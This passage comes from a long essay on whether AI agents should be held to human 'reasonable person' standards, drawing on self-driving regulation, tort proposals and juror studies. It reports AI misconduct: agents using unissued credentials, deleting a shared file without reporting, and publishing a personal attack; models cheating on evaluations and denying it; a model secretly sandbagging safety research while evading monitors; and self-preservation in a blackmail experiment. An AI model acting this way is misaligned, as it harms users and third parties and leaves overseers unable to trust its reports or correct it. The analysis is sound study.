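If vagueness rules out the higher standard, it should also count against the chosen one, because the department found that no clear definition of "careful and competent" had emerged from the responses. The argument from delay is better, but it can justify too low a standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in a transport newsletter, concedes that every kilometre a safer-than-average vehicle doesn't drive is driven by a human who may be impaired or exhausted, but points out that this would justify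 deploying anything that beats the average, however it behaves around children. Delay is a reason to stop raising the standard at some point, but it doesn't show that "careful and competent" is the right point.

### Why beating the average can mean little

Most claims that self-driving vehicles are safer than people compare a fleet's crash rate with the rate for human drivers in general. A short calculation shows how much the drunk and distracted can distort such a comparison. Suppose that they drive 5% of all miles and have 40% of all serious crashes (both figures are invented). Everyone else then has 60% of the crashes over 95% of the miles, so their crash rate, as a share of the average, is

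0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63

A vehicle that crashes 20% less often than the average still crashes 27% more often than drivers who are sober and paying attention.

The best-known real figures come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its peer-reviewed research covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. *Automated vehicles* summarises the results: compared with human drivers, Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. In a separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which used data from Waymo, its vehicles had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than drivers overall.

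Most of a reduction this large remains when the comparison is with careful drivers. With the invented shares above, a fleet that is 85% below the average is still 76% below the sober and attentive drivers. Impaired and distracted people would have to account for about 86% of all serious crashes for the advantage to disappear. Human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020, but that figure includes misjudgements by people who were sober and watching the road, so it does not measure the share due to impairment and distraction. The distinction between average and careful drivers therefore matters most for a developer whose vehicles are only slightly better than average. The department warns that Waymo's results may not carry over to other companies or to British roads.

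Another weakness of fleet figures, which correcting the average won't fix, is that a fleet can have an excellent record and still drive too fast past schools. Changing Lanes credits this line of criticism to Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, and applies it to a Waymo vehicle that struck a child near a school in January 2026. A careful driver slows down when children are nearby, before any of them runs into the road. Waymo also compares its vehicles with a hypothetical human who is always alert but not necessarily cautious.

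The department rejected calls for a numerical British standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. One reason was that small early fleets can't produce enough data. If careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles, an equally safe fleet has a probability of e^(−n/10) of covering n million miles without one, which falls to 5% when n reaches 30. A pilot scheme of 50 vehicles, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would therefore need 15 years without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as careful drivers.

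### Ten principles and a filtered sample

The draft statement turns the careful and competent driver into a list of behaviours. Condensed, its ten principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
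7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. suit the territory where they operate.

Under the last principle, a developer that uses data on human drivers to show that its vehicle is safe should use data that is sufficiently representative of British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This matters well beyond driving because it shows that researchers don't have to imagine a careful human. They can take a sample of real people, exclude the careless ones, and measure the rest.

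The result depends a good deal on how the sample is chosen. If the company with the migration job keeps only workers who follow its rules, it drops all 24 who used the credential, and the rate among the remaining 176 is zero. But the company assumed that answer when it picked the sample. We can use a filtered panel to learn how rule-abiding people handle matters the rules leave open, such as how long to wait for a manager before reporting failure, but not to learn whether breaking the rule was wrong.

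For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This may avoid some of these problems, because such people exist and the examining body selects them for reasons unrelated to the vehicle under test. A company could similarly compare its agent with the administrators whom its auditors already trust with passwords.

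The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry has objected that the draft sets no specific competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate automated vehicles. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and that the minister confirmed monitoring would continue once the vehicles are on the road. The government does not appear to have published its response yet. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027. A transport minister, Lightwood (2025), in *Driverless Vehicles*, put full implementation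 of the Act in the second half of that year.

### The international rule

The United Nations uses nearly the same words in its rules on automated driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the rules require both freedom from unreasonable safety risk and performance at least at the level of "a competent and careful human driver". A vehicle could meet the second requirement but fail the first if it matched a careful human in every manoeuvre but carried a risk that humans don't, such as a software fault that affects the whole fleet at once.

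A UN forum approved the regulation in June 2026 with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States (UN News, 2026). Under the formal notice dated 30 July, countries that belong to the underlying treaty have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 as UN Regulation No. 185 unless more than a fifth of them object.

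Manufacturers would have a lot of freedom to decide what "competent and careful driver" means under the wording proposed for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* of UNECE, the UN body responsible for vehicle rules. The wording treats the phrase as a general concept, and each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies that concept. A manufacturer may use a reference driver model (a mathematical model of a human driver), a list of behaviours, or both, and no approach is presumed better. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a vote on the guidance could take place in March 2027.

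This is understandable, since no regulator has a definition to impose, but it brings back a problem that an independent sample would avoid, because the developer has a stake in the result and chooses the human that its own vehicle has to match. The authority that approves the vehicle can reject the developer's explanation, but it needs a basis for judging it. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a British paper for October 2026 pointing out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provisions for assessing them. A new international workshop on how to apply the regulation first met the same month.

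### The exemplary professional in developers' own rules

AI developers have written similar standards for agents that work in offices. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Claude should then adjust for how it differs from that person. Anthropic's stated reason is that as AI takes over more of society's work, the standards of that work shouldn't fall below those of good human professionals.

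As in the British draft, the imagined human comes with a list, which includes doing careful work when nobody will check it, staying within one's instructions and authority, and handling any access responsibly. These items are already enough to decide the case of the stray credential, so imagining the professional seems to add nothing.

The constitution departs furthest from a plain human standard where it adjusts for Claude's differences from a human professional. Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or step out to consult a colleague, and many people try persistently to make it misbehave. It also works at a scale that no professional does, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a database administrator accepts a 1% risk of corrupting the customer records, and we consider this reasonable. If a model makes the same choice in 10,000 companies, about 100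 will have corrupted records. An administrator who knew that 9,999 others were about to copy her decision might well decide differently. Anthropic concludes that Claude may need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high, but there is no formula for how cautious, so two people could apply the test honestly and disagree.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, uses the comparison less. The 2025 version compares the assistant to a conscientious employee to work out when it should refuse a request, since such an employee might refuse to help a manager break the law. Most of the document is direct instructions, including a ranking of whose orders take priority. It requires agents to act only within an agreed scope of autonomy, and that rule would probably settle the credential case without comparing the model to an employee.

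Writing down an ideal doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at its colleague's protein file, but then opened the file. The model had evidently worked out what a good professional would do, so a clearer standard would not have helped.

### Does the imagined human add anything to the list?

The British government and Anthropic both started with an exemplary human and ended up with a list. A sceptic can reasonably ask why anyone should keep the human. A vehicle would have to satisfy all ten principles to be authorised, and whether it also resembled a careful driver would make no difference. Gardner's view that the reasonable person is simply the justified person supports this objection, because anyone who invokes the reasonable person still has to decide what is justified and could state that directly.

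Defenders can reply that nobody can apply the list without picturing the careful and competent human. The third principle, for example, calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" when a hazard appears, and the fourth for safe margins, but neither gives a number of metres or seconds. An examiner deciding whether a vehicle left a cyclist enough room in the rain will think of how much room a good driver leaves. The principles can also conflict. A pedestrian who may step out is a reason to brake, while a car close behind is a reason not to brake sharply. Nothing in the list fixes the balance between responding to hazards and behaving predictably, though careful drivers strike it every day.

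The reply is good, but it works only if somebody knows what careful drivers do. Researchers can define a safe margin as the room that trainee examiners leave for cyclists in the rain, measure it, and tell developers in advance. An examiner who instead imagines how much room a careful driver would leave is relying on her own opinion. The ideal human is most useful for deciding which real people to observe, and adds little if nobody observes them.

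Developers also need to know the standard before something goes wrong. Professional drivers differ in how they approach schools and parked cars, and we usually decide which of them was careless after an accident, by reviewing the scene. Changing Lanes warns that if every crash counts as proof that the vehicle should have been more careful, no vehicle can ever be cleared. Companies might respond by keeping their fleets to wide, empty roads. The essay proposes fixed requirements for obviously dangerous places, such as school zones at drop-off time. Elsewhere, investigators would review what the vehicle perceived and how it responded, and regulators would commit beforehand not to treat a bad outcome as proof of fault. Medicine and aviation already judge professionals' decisions afterwards without treating every bad result as negligence. Under this approach, written rules cover the dangers people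 can foresee, and human judgement covers the rest.

A list of behaviours is also less reliable evidence of safety when the driver is a machine. The department expects that vehicles that show the right behaviours will, taken together, be as safe as careful drivers. Driving tests rest on a similar inference, which works tolerably well for people. A learner who handles roundabouts properly for forty minutes probably also knows not to drive into floodwater. A machine could handle roundabouts perfectly and still drive into floodwater, which is a good reason for the Act to require yearly monitoring of how the vehicles actually perform.

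For some tasks, even the best human driver's conduct can't show how well a self-driving vehicle should perform. Respondents wanted these vehicles to detect their own faults and share what they learn across a fleet, and the ninth principle requires them to stay within the limits of their design. No human driver has had to stop at the edge of a mapped district because she can't drive beyond it, or has been able to pass on the lesson of a near miss to thousands of others overnight.

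## The case for a standard not taken from human conduct

We expect a pocket calculator to be right every time because it can be, however often a careful accountant gets a sum wrong. The third position applies the same reasoning to some acts of some AI agents, because agents differ from people in ways that matter. The standard could instead be the performance of other software, a set of safety features that every agent must have, or an absolute rule such as the ban on unissued credentials.

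Someone who holds this position can still compare agents with people in other respects. They might judge an agent's emails against those of a tactful colleague, yet think it irrelevant that 12% of office workers would have used the stray password.

### Legal proposals

American law already has a way to judge machines without asking what a person would have done. Under strict liability, a manufacturer is by default liable for injuries caused by a defective product, even if it took every care. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott uses crane accidents to show how oddly this fits with negligence law. An operator who mistakes the drop-off point and lets a steel frame fall on a passer-by is liable for negligence. If software runs the crane and makes the same mistake, the law treats the accident as a product defect, as if the crane had tipped over.

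Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, another legal scholar, finds the same anomaly in medicine, where the rules for a wrong diagnosis depend on whether a doctor or an algorithm made it. She proposed a "reasonable algorithm" as the counterpart of the reasonable doctor. Some software would still count as an ordinary product, and *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2019) considers where to draw that line. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) concludes that courts can generally apply a reasonableness test to software that learns, as long as the test allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions.

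Allowing for the differences between software and people could make the test stricter or more lenient. We might partly excuse a radiologist who misses a faint tumour at the end of a long shift, but software does not get tired. Software might, however, misread an image that a radiologist would read without trouble, because the image came from an unfamiliar brand of scanner. A court would have to decide whether that weakness excuses the mistake or shows that the hospital should not have used the software.

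In the first of two stages leading to Abbott's "reasonable computer" standard, a manufacturer that proves its software is safer on average than a person would be liable only for negligence, and a court would compare the software's act with a reasonable person's. Abbott wants to speed up the switch to safer machines. Suppose a human driver causes one death every 100 million miles and a computer driver one every billion. If each drives ten billion miles, they cause 110 deaths in total. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second computer like the original reduces it to 20.

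In the second stage, the reasonable computer replaces the reasonable person, even when the defendant is human. Abbott imagines a child running into the road 150 feet ahead of a driver, who is travelling at 40 miles an hour and hits the child. If the same car under software control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver is liable, even if no human could have reacted in time. Every human driver would then be like the man with the haystack, who was liable despite doing his best. Drivers would not be liable if they had no affordable automated alternative, or if they skidded on ice that the software could not have handled either. A court would compare a self-driving car that hit the child with other self-driving cars.

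*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes treating an algorithm as negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same kind of thing. Suppose people drive 90 million miles with 90 crashes, while AI systems drive 10 million miles with 2. The combined rate is 0.92 crashes per million miles, so a vehicle with a rate of 0.8 passes. If AI systems take over half of the driving and everyone's own rate stays the same, the combined rate falls to 0.6 and the same vehicle fails, so the standard becomes stricter as machines spread. But it shares a weakness with other fleet figures, since a vehicle with a good record would seem to pass however it drove in the case before the court.

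Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, drops the comparison of conduct and looks at how the developer built the agent. Under this "Reasonable Agent Standard", an agent needs four features:

- **Confirmation before high-risk steps.** The agent must describe the step and get approval if it is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences.
- **Visible uncertainty.** When people may rely on its advice, the agent must show its sources and how confident it is.
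- **Regular checks against the user's goals.** These matter most in long tasks and sensitive areas.
- **Tamper-evident logs.** Investigators must be able to reconstruct what the agent did and who approved it.

In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A court applying the standard would ask whether the agent could commit its user to a large payment without confirmation, rather than whether a human assistant would have signed. If it could, the developer or the company that deployed it may be liable.

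In another of Yao's cases, a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent reportedly published a personal attack on him. Plenty of people have written something nasty after a rejection, so the agent might look fairly ordinary next to a human panel. Under Yao's standard that would be no defence, because the developer should have made the agent get someone's approval before it published claims about a real person.

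Yao argues that courts can check for these features without judging whether an AI system's output was reasonable, which would take expertise that most judges and juries lack. But a court would still have to decide which steps are high-risk, and an agent could have all four features and still behave badly in a situation that nobody had classified as risky. The proposal is also untested. Yao acknowledges that users may get into the habit of approving everything, and that the company most likely to be sued usually controls the logs. Courts could respond by treating missing records as evidence against that company.

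*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent owes the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", and special skills raise the standard. By analogy, an AI agent built for database work would have to take more care over the migration than a general-purpose agent. This seems fair, but Kolt warns that rich developers might avoid building specialised agents to escape the higher standard, leaving that work to smaller companies whose agents may be less safe. A court could reduce this problem by basing the standard on the job, so that any agent trusted with customer records had to meet the specialist's level.

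Suppose the agent's use of the credential corrupted some customer records, and a customer lost money as a result. The case would depend on different facts under each proposal.

| Proposal | Main ground for finding fault |
|---|---|
| Abbott's reasonable computer | Comparable software would have left the credential alone |
| Chagal-Feferkorn's reasonable algorithm | The shortcut was unreasonable for software with this agent's strengths and weaknesses |
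| Diamantis's combined rate | The agent causes such losses more often than people and AI systems together |
| Yao's required features | The developer let the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation |
| The agency-law rule that Kolt discusses | The agent took less care than similar agents normally take |

The office workers' 12% would not decide the case under any of them.

### Differences between agents and people

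The simplest reason to abandon the human comparison is that an agent may be able to do much more than a person. Suppose the company's database holds two million customer records, and the migration garbles one in every 10,000. A careful administrator might check 500 records afterwards, with about a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking every record at ten seconds each would take her more than 5,500 hours and cost about $222,000 at $40 an hour. An agent might check them all for $50. If the undetected errors would cost the company $5,000, then under the Hand formula it is reasonable for the administrator to check only a sample, but careless for the agent to do the same.

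Agents also lack abilities that people take for granted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes tests of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A person in the same office might have known about the other team's project without looking it up, but an agent may know only what is in its instructions and the files it opens. It may therefore need a rule that would be fussy for a person, such as never deleting a shared file until its owner replies.

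*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, goes further and argues that people can wrong others simply by handing over work that calls for human care to something that can't perceive, interpret or act as a person would. They should pay for the resulting harm even if handing over the work was reasonable. On this account, the company could not avoid liability by showing that its agent was as careful as software can be.

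Copies of a model may also fail together. Suppose a second worker must independently approve any use of a stray credential. If 12% of workers would try to use it and 12% would approve its use, it gets used in only 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4%, of cases. Now suppose an agent would try to use it in 4% of cases, and the company has a copy of the agent do the checking. If the copy always makes the same choice as the original, the credential gets used in 4% of cases. That is almost three times the rate for a pair of workers, although a single agent tries to use the credential only a third as often as a single worker. Real copies would probably agree less often than this, but we can't infer how much less from the workers' 12%.

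Agents can also influence each other, as Sumer Vaid's November 2026 study of cheating among agents found. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, and the habit carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. People pick up bad habits from colleagues too, but a cheating rate measured on agents working alone could badly underestimate how much they cheat when a company runs hundreds of them together.

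Finally, some human excuses may not apply to agents. We are lenient towards people who break a rule to save their own lives, which is why the dispute over the blackmail experiment was partly about self-preservation. Some of the 24 workers who used the credential may have feared losing their jobs if they missed the deadline, and most of us would judge them less harshly for that. An agent has no livelihood to lose. If the company ran its panel again and promised that nobody would suffer for a missed deadline, the share using the credential might fall from 12% to 3%, and the lower figure would be the fairer comparison. Training can give an agent a strong tendency to finish a task no matter what, but that doesn't excuse the agent's conduct and is a reason for the developer to change the training.

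### A lower rate but more incidents

An agent that uses the credential in 4% of its runs does so a third as often as the office workers. But over a million runs, it uses the credential 40,000 times, while the 200 workers used it 24 times.

Whether the agent makes things worse depends on how much of the work people would otherwise have done. If they would have done all million migrations, they would have used the credential 120,000 times at their rate of 12%, so the agent's 40,000 uses are 80,000 fewer. But cheap agents also take on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If people would have done only 5,000 of these migrations, they would have used the credential 600 times, and the agent's total is about 67 times higher. The agent would need a rate of 0.06% to keep the total at 600. That target would be demanding, and it ignores any good the other 995,000 migrations did.

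Volume also changes which precautions are worth taking. In the earlier example, each skipped approval caused an expected $500 in damage. Suppose that retraining the agent to leave stray credentials alone would cost $2 million. A company that runs the agent 5,000 times can expect it to use stray credentials 200 times and cause $100,000 in damage, so under the Hand formula the company would not be careless if it left the agent as it is. Across all million runs, the developer can expect 40,000 uses and $20 million in damage, so the developer would be careless if it didn't retrain the agent. An office manager has no comparable option, because training one worker doesn't change how the other 199 behave.

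This is the strongest argument for a separate standard, but it mostly concerns the developer. It shows that whoever can prevent all 40,000 uses of the credential at once has a much stronger duty to do so than someone who can prevent only one. It doesn't show that any single use is worse because a machine did it.

### Conduct that developers reject even when people do it

People cheat on tests and cut corners at work, but those who test AI models rarely treat that as a defence. Gray Swan's cheating score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Lower is better, and a model gets no credit for matching people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 8.0% and 62.8%. Even an agent with a 0.8% rate would cheat in 8,000 of a million similar runs.

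One reason to judge models more strictly than people is that minor cheating may predict serious cheating, as Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. We are usually slower to draw that conclusion about people, and few employers assume that someone who takes pens home will embezzle. The inference can also fail for models. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cheats at very different rates in office work and board games. Low-stakes cheating is a good reason to test a model on higher-stakes tasks, but it can't replace that test.

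A better reason is that cheating can make a test's results unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem able to do a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the cybersecurity tests, in which models had to find hidden strings of text by an intended route. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. The model's results would be no more trustworthy if human candidates cheated at the same rate.

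CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the models often failed to acknowledge their cheating. When users challenged them, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. More capable models were not more likely to cheat, and the researchers attributed the cheating to training methods. This supports holding developers to a stricter standard than we hold people to, since a developer can change how it trains a model. CyberScoop adds that the problem could grow even if cheating rates stay constant, as the volume calculation would suggest.

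The human comparison is harder to reject when many people would sympathise with the conduct. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, and about 16% when framed as research into making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring.

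Employees who object to a project sometimes deliberately do less than they could too, and if the project is bad enough, we may admire them for it. OpenAI accepted part of this defence, saying that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, but it objected to the concealment. A company that relies on models for research needs to know whether a poor result means that the idea failed or that the model deliberately underperformed, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the behaviour. An employer also wants honest objections from its staff, but one employee who quietly holds back affects far less work than a model used throughout a laboratory.

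Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires more of models than most employers could ask of their staff. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. In the credential case, the agent could ask for permission or report failure but could not use the password, however urgent the deadline. A good employee might also leave the password alone, but shutdown has no close human equivalent. A dismissed worker can appeal or sue, and we don't expect anyone to accept being killed because an employer has doubts about them.

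The stricter demand makes sense if we can't be sure what a model will do. Stopping a sound model by mistake usually causes some delay, whereas failing to stop a dangerous one could do far more harm. This argument would be weaker if models turned out to have interests that shutdown harms. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used a human comparison to support a similar rule, arguing that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of what a developer wants from its models, not of how they behave.

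### Can people still set the standard?

Defenders of human panels can answer many of these points by changing the panel's instructions. The company could ask its 200 workers to imagine that a million copies will make the same choice, that they can check every record in minutes, and that nobody will lose a job over the deadline. Some of the 24 who used the credential would probably refuse to make its use a general policy.

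But nobody can put an office worker in that situation and watch what she does. The conduct panel would become a judgement panel, and the first position would lose its main advantage, which is evidence of how people behave when following the rules has a downside for them. A worker choosing a rule for somebody else's agent doesn't have to wait for the manager or explain the missed deadline, so she may choose a rule too strict for anyone to work under.

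Another reply is that the law already adjusts human standards for ability. Courts compare a surgeon with other surgeons, so they could compare a fast and tireless agent with an imagined person who has the same abilities. This works reasonably well for greater ability, but it is harder to apply to an agent's volume of actions and number of copies, because no person acts a million times at once. The best human comparison for those may be an engineer who approves a design for mass production, since she also makes one decision that affects a million outcomes. A careful engineer would consider the total harm and the chance that every unit fails in the same way. Courts could then still use a human standard, but it would apply to the developer rather than the agent.

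The most serious reply is that a standard not based on human conduct may end up being controlled by the companies it is meant to bind. Microsoft wrote its own code, and OpenAI decided which of its model's refusals would have been justified. Comparing software with other software doesn't solve this. Abbott suggests that a court could define the reasonable computer by the customary, the average or the safest technology, and the choice could decide the case. If Gray Swan's scores were the measure, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, would fail a standard based on the safest model but might pass one based on common practice. If every developer's models cheated often, they would all pass a standard based on common practice.

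Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, discusses the related question of whether to judge AI developers as ordinary defendants or as professionals, like doctors. It quotes the legal scholar Choi's warning that under a professional standard the "law will enforce the customary practices among the AI community". That could help people in the industry who push for better practices by giving their principles legal weight. It could also protect industry-wide bad habits, much as custom might have protected the tugs without radios.

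Someone other than the developers could set the standard, however. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls for government institutions or credibly neutral experts with the power to investigate and reduce the risks of the most advanced AI. Gray Swan already writes its own tests and keeps the questions private to keep them out of training data. An outside body could likewise ban an agent from using credentials it wasn't issued, without asking what office workers would do.

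Even then, evidence about human conduct would have some use. An outside body that allows a 1% failure rate has to explain why it didn't choose 0.1% or 5%, and a measured human rate gives it a starting point that no developer controls. A low failure rate also doesn't show whether the people affected can understand a mistake and work around it, which is Rane's concern. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who argue that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent in place of a human one. A court can't enforce that without knowing how much care the human would have owed.

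## Whether "reasonable" means average or ideal to ordinary people

If an AI agent's use of a stray credential reached an American court, jurors with no legal training and little guidance would probably decide whether it was reasonable. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) notes that the judge may not be allowed to answer jurors' questions about the instruction, and cites a mock-jury study in which fewer than 40% of participants could identify the correct definition of negligence. Jurors therefore have to rely on what they already mean by "reasonable", and that would determine how much the company's panel of 200 office workers could sway them.

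The standard also applies to people who never go to court. A driver in fog has to choose a reasonable speed before any judge has said what that is, so the standard only works if "reasonable" means much the same to her as to whoever judges her later. Members of a judgement panel will also use the word in its everyday sense, even if the researchers meant something else by it.

### Between the average and the ideal

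In 2018, Tobia tested the rival views by asking people for numbers. On the statistical view, the amount people call reasonable should match what they think is average. On the prescriptive view, it should match what they think is ideal, and on the hybrid view it should fall between the two.

Tobia began with twenty everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day, from an earlier study by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe. That study had found that what people call "normal" tends to fall between the average and the ideal. Tobia asked 48 people, recruited online, for the reasonable amount of each quantity, and compared their answers with the averages and ideals from that study. Another 59 people first read how juries use the word "reasonable" and then gave the "legally reasonable" amount. For a third experiment, he wrote thirteen questions closer to real legal disputes and divided 217 people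 into four groups. He asked one group for the average amount, one for the ideal, one for the reasonable and one for the legally reasonable.

One question was how many weeks a person waits for trial on a criminal charge. The mean answers were 17.13 weeks for the average, 6.92 for the ideal, 11.02 for the reasonable and 9.57 for the legally reasonable wait. The reasonable figure is therefore

(17.13 − 11.02) / (17.13 − 6.92) = 0.60

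or 60% of the way from the average to the ideal. The legally reasonable figure is 74% of the way.

The same pattern appeared for 17 of the 20 everyday quantities, and for 18 of the 20 when people had juries in mind. It appeared for 11 of the 13 legal quantities, with or without the legal explanation. Tobia put the chance rate at one third, since a number can fall below the other two, between them or above them.

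Tobia also found that the average and the ideal together predicted the reasonable figure better than either did alone. When people judged the everyday quantities with juries in mind, the two had almost equal weight (0.49 each). For the legal quantities, the ideal had nearly twice the weight of the average (0.65 against 0.36). Without the legal explanation, the weight of the average fell to 0.18, which missed the strict significance threshold he had set because he was running many tests. People therefore seem to lean towards the ideal on the kinds of question that courts handle.

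The reasonable figure was nearly always on the average's side of the ideal. This counts against a possible defense of the prescriptive view, which Tobia considered, that people disagree about the ideal and "reasonable" is just their compromise between different ideals. If that were true, the reasonable figure should be above the ideal about as often as below it.

The reasonable amount tends to fall between the average and the ideal, but there are several reasons not to rely on this pattern too heavily. One is that knowing the average and the ideal for a new situation isn't enough to work out the reasonable amount. The reasonable number of lies to tell in a week was 96% of the way from the average to the ideal, while the reasonable number of romantic partners in a lifetime was only 8% of the way.

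Some answers are also hard to explain on any theory. People thought that car manufacturers spend 13% of their profits on extra safety features, that 22% would be ideal, and that 32% would be reasonable. With only about 54 people in each group, a few odd answers can change the mean a lot. Participants also estimated that the average person cheats on their taxes by $605, and put the ideal amount at $136 and the legally reasonable amount at $247. Perhaps they accepted some cheating because it is common. But the question asked for a number, and someone who thinks that no tax fraud is reasonable could only say so by entering zero.

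A more basic problem is that these are group means, and no participant gave all three figures (average, ideal and reasonable) for the same item. Suppose half of people use "reasonable" to mean average and the other half use it to mean ideal. The first half would say 17 weeks for the criminal trial and the second half 7, for a mean of 12. That is close to the 11 weeks Tobia found, although nobody in this example has a hybrid concept. Tobia accepts that individuals may not follow the pattern, and points out that juries also combine several people's views. But jurors have to argue their way to a verdict and can't just average their views.

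### What others do and what precautions cost

Jurors judge conduct more often than quantities, and the four experiments Jaeger published in 2021 are closer to that task. In the first, 99 people recruited online decided four invented lawsuits under a standard jury instruction from Delaware. In one case, a man suffered burns in a road accident involving a company truck that carried chemicals. Reinforced sides would have prevented his injuries, but the company had bought ordinary trucks.

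Jaeger told participants that either 10% or 90% of those in the company's position would have bought the reinforced trucks, and that these trucks would save society an expected $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra. Under the Hand formula, only the cost and the expected savings matter, so the company was careless if the extra cost was $25,000 but not if it was $75,000.

Participants did the opposite of what the formula recommends. When 90% of others would have taken the precaution, 77% of verdicts went against the defendant, compared with 49% when only 10% would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made no statistically significant difference. This may have been because 90% against 10% is a more striking contrast than $75,000 against $25,000, so Jaeger ran a second experiment with 111 people in which the precaution cost either nine times the expected harm or a ninth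 of it. Cost still had no effect, while the behaviour of others moved the share of negligence verdicts from 59% to 77%.

The remaining two experiments left out the costs and used five levels, from 0% to 90% of others taking the precaution. Jaeger wanted to know whether people condemn a defendant for doing worse than most, in which case verdicts should change at around 50%, or for doing worse than the most careful few, in which case they should change at around 10%. Negligence ratings rose fairly steadily with the percentage, with no clear jump at either point. Among 60 people judging companies, 10 gave verdicts that fit the 10% standard and 5 gave verdicts that fit the 50% standard. Among 53 people judging individuals who had failed to see, hear, remember or react in time, or had made a poor decision, 4 fit the 10% standard and 18 fit the 50% standard. Most people in both experiments fit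 neither standard.

Lay judges therefore consider what others do, but that alone does not decide their verdicts. Across the four experiments, 50.5% of verdicts went against the defendant even when only 10% of people would have done better. In the third experiment, each participant also judged one case in which nobody would have taken the precaution. The mean rating was 10.9, near the midpoint of a scale from 0 (certain that the defendant was not negligent) to 21 (certain that it was). Like Learned Hand in the case of the tugs without radios, these participants did not think an entire trade's neglect settled the matter.

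Tobia and colleagues raise an objection that a defender of the Hand formula might make, which is that the Delaware instruction encourages people to think about custom by defining negligence as a lack of "ordinary care". They answer that real instructions are worded like this and rarely mention costs and benefits. That is a good defence if we want to predict verdicts, but a weaker one if we want to know what "reasonable" means by itself.

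Jaeger's design can't show whether people treated the percentages as part of what makes conduct reasonable or only as evidence of what the company ought to have done. Someone who thinks "reasonable" means "right" could still take notice when 90% of companies buy the safer truck, because that suggests the truck is practical and the danger well known. The difference may not matter much to a company deciding whether to pay for a panel, since the panel's result would influence a jury either way.

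### Jaeger's later experiments

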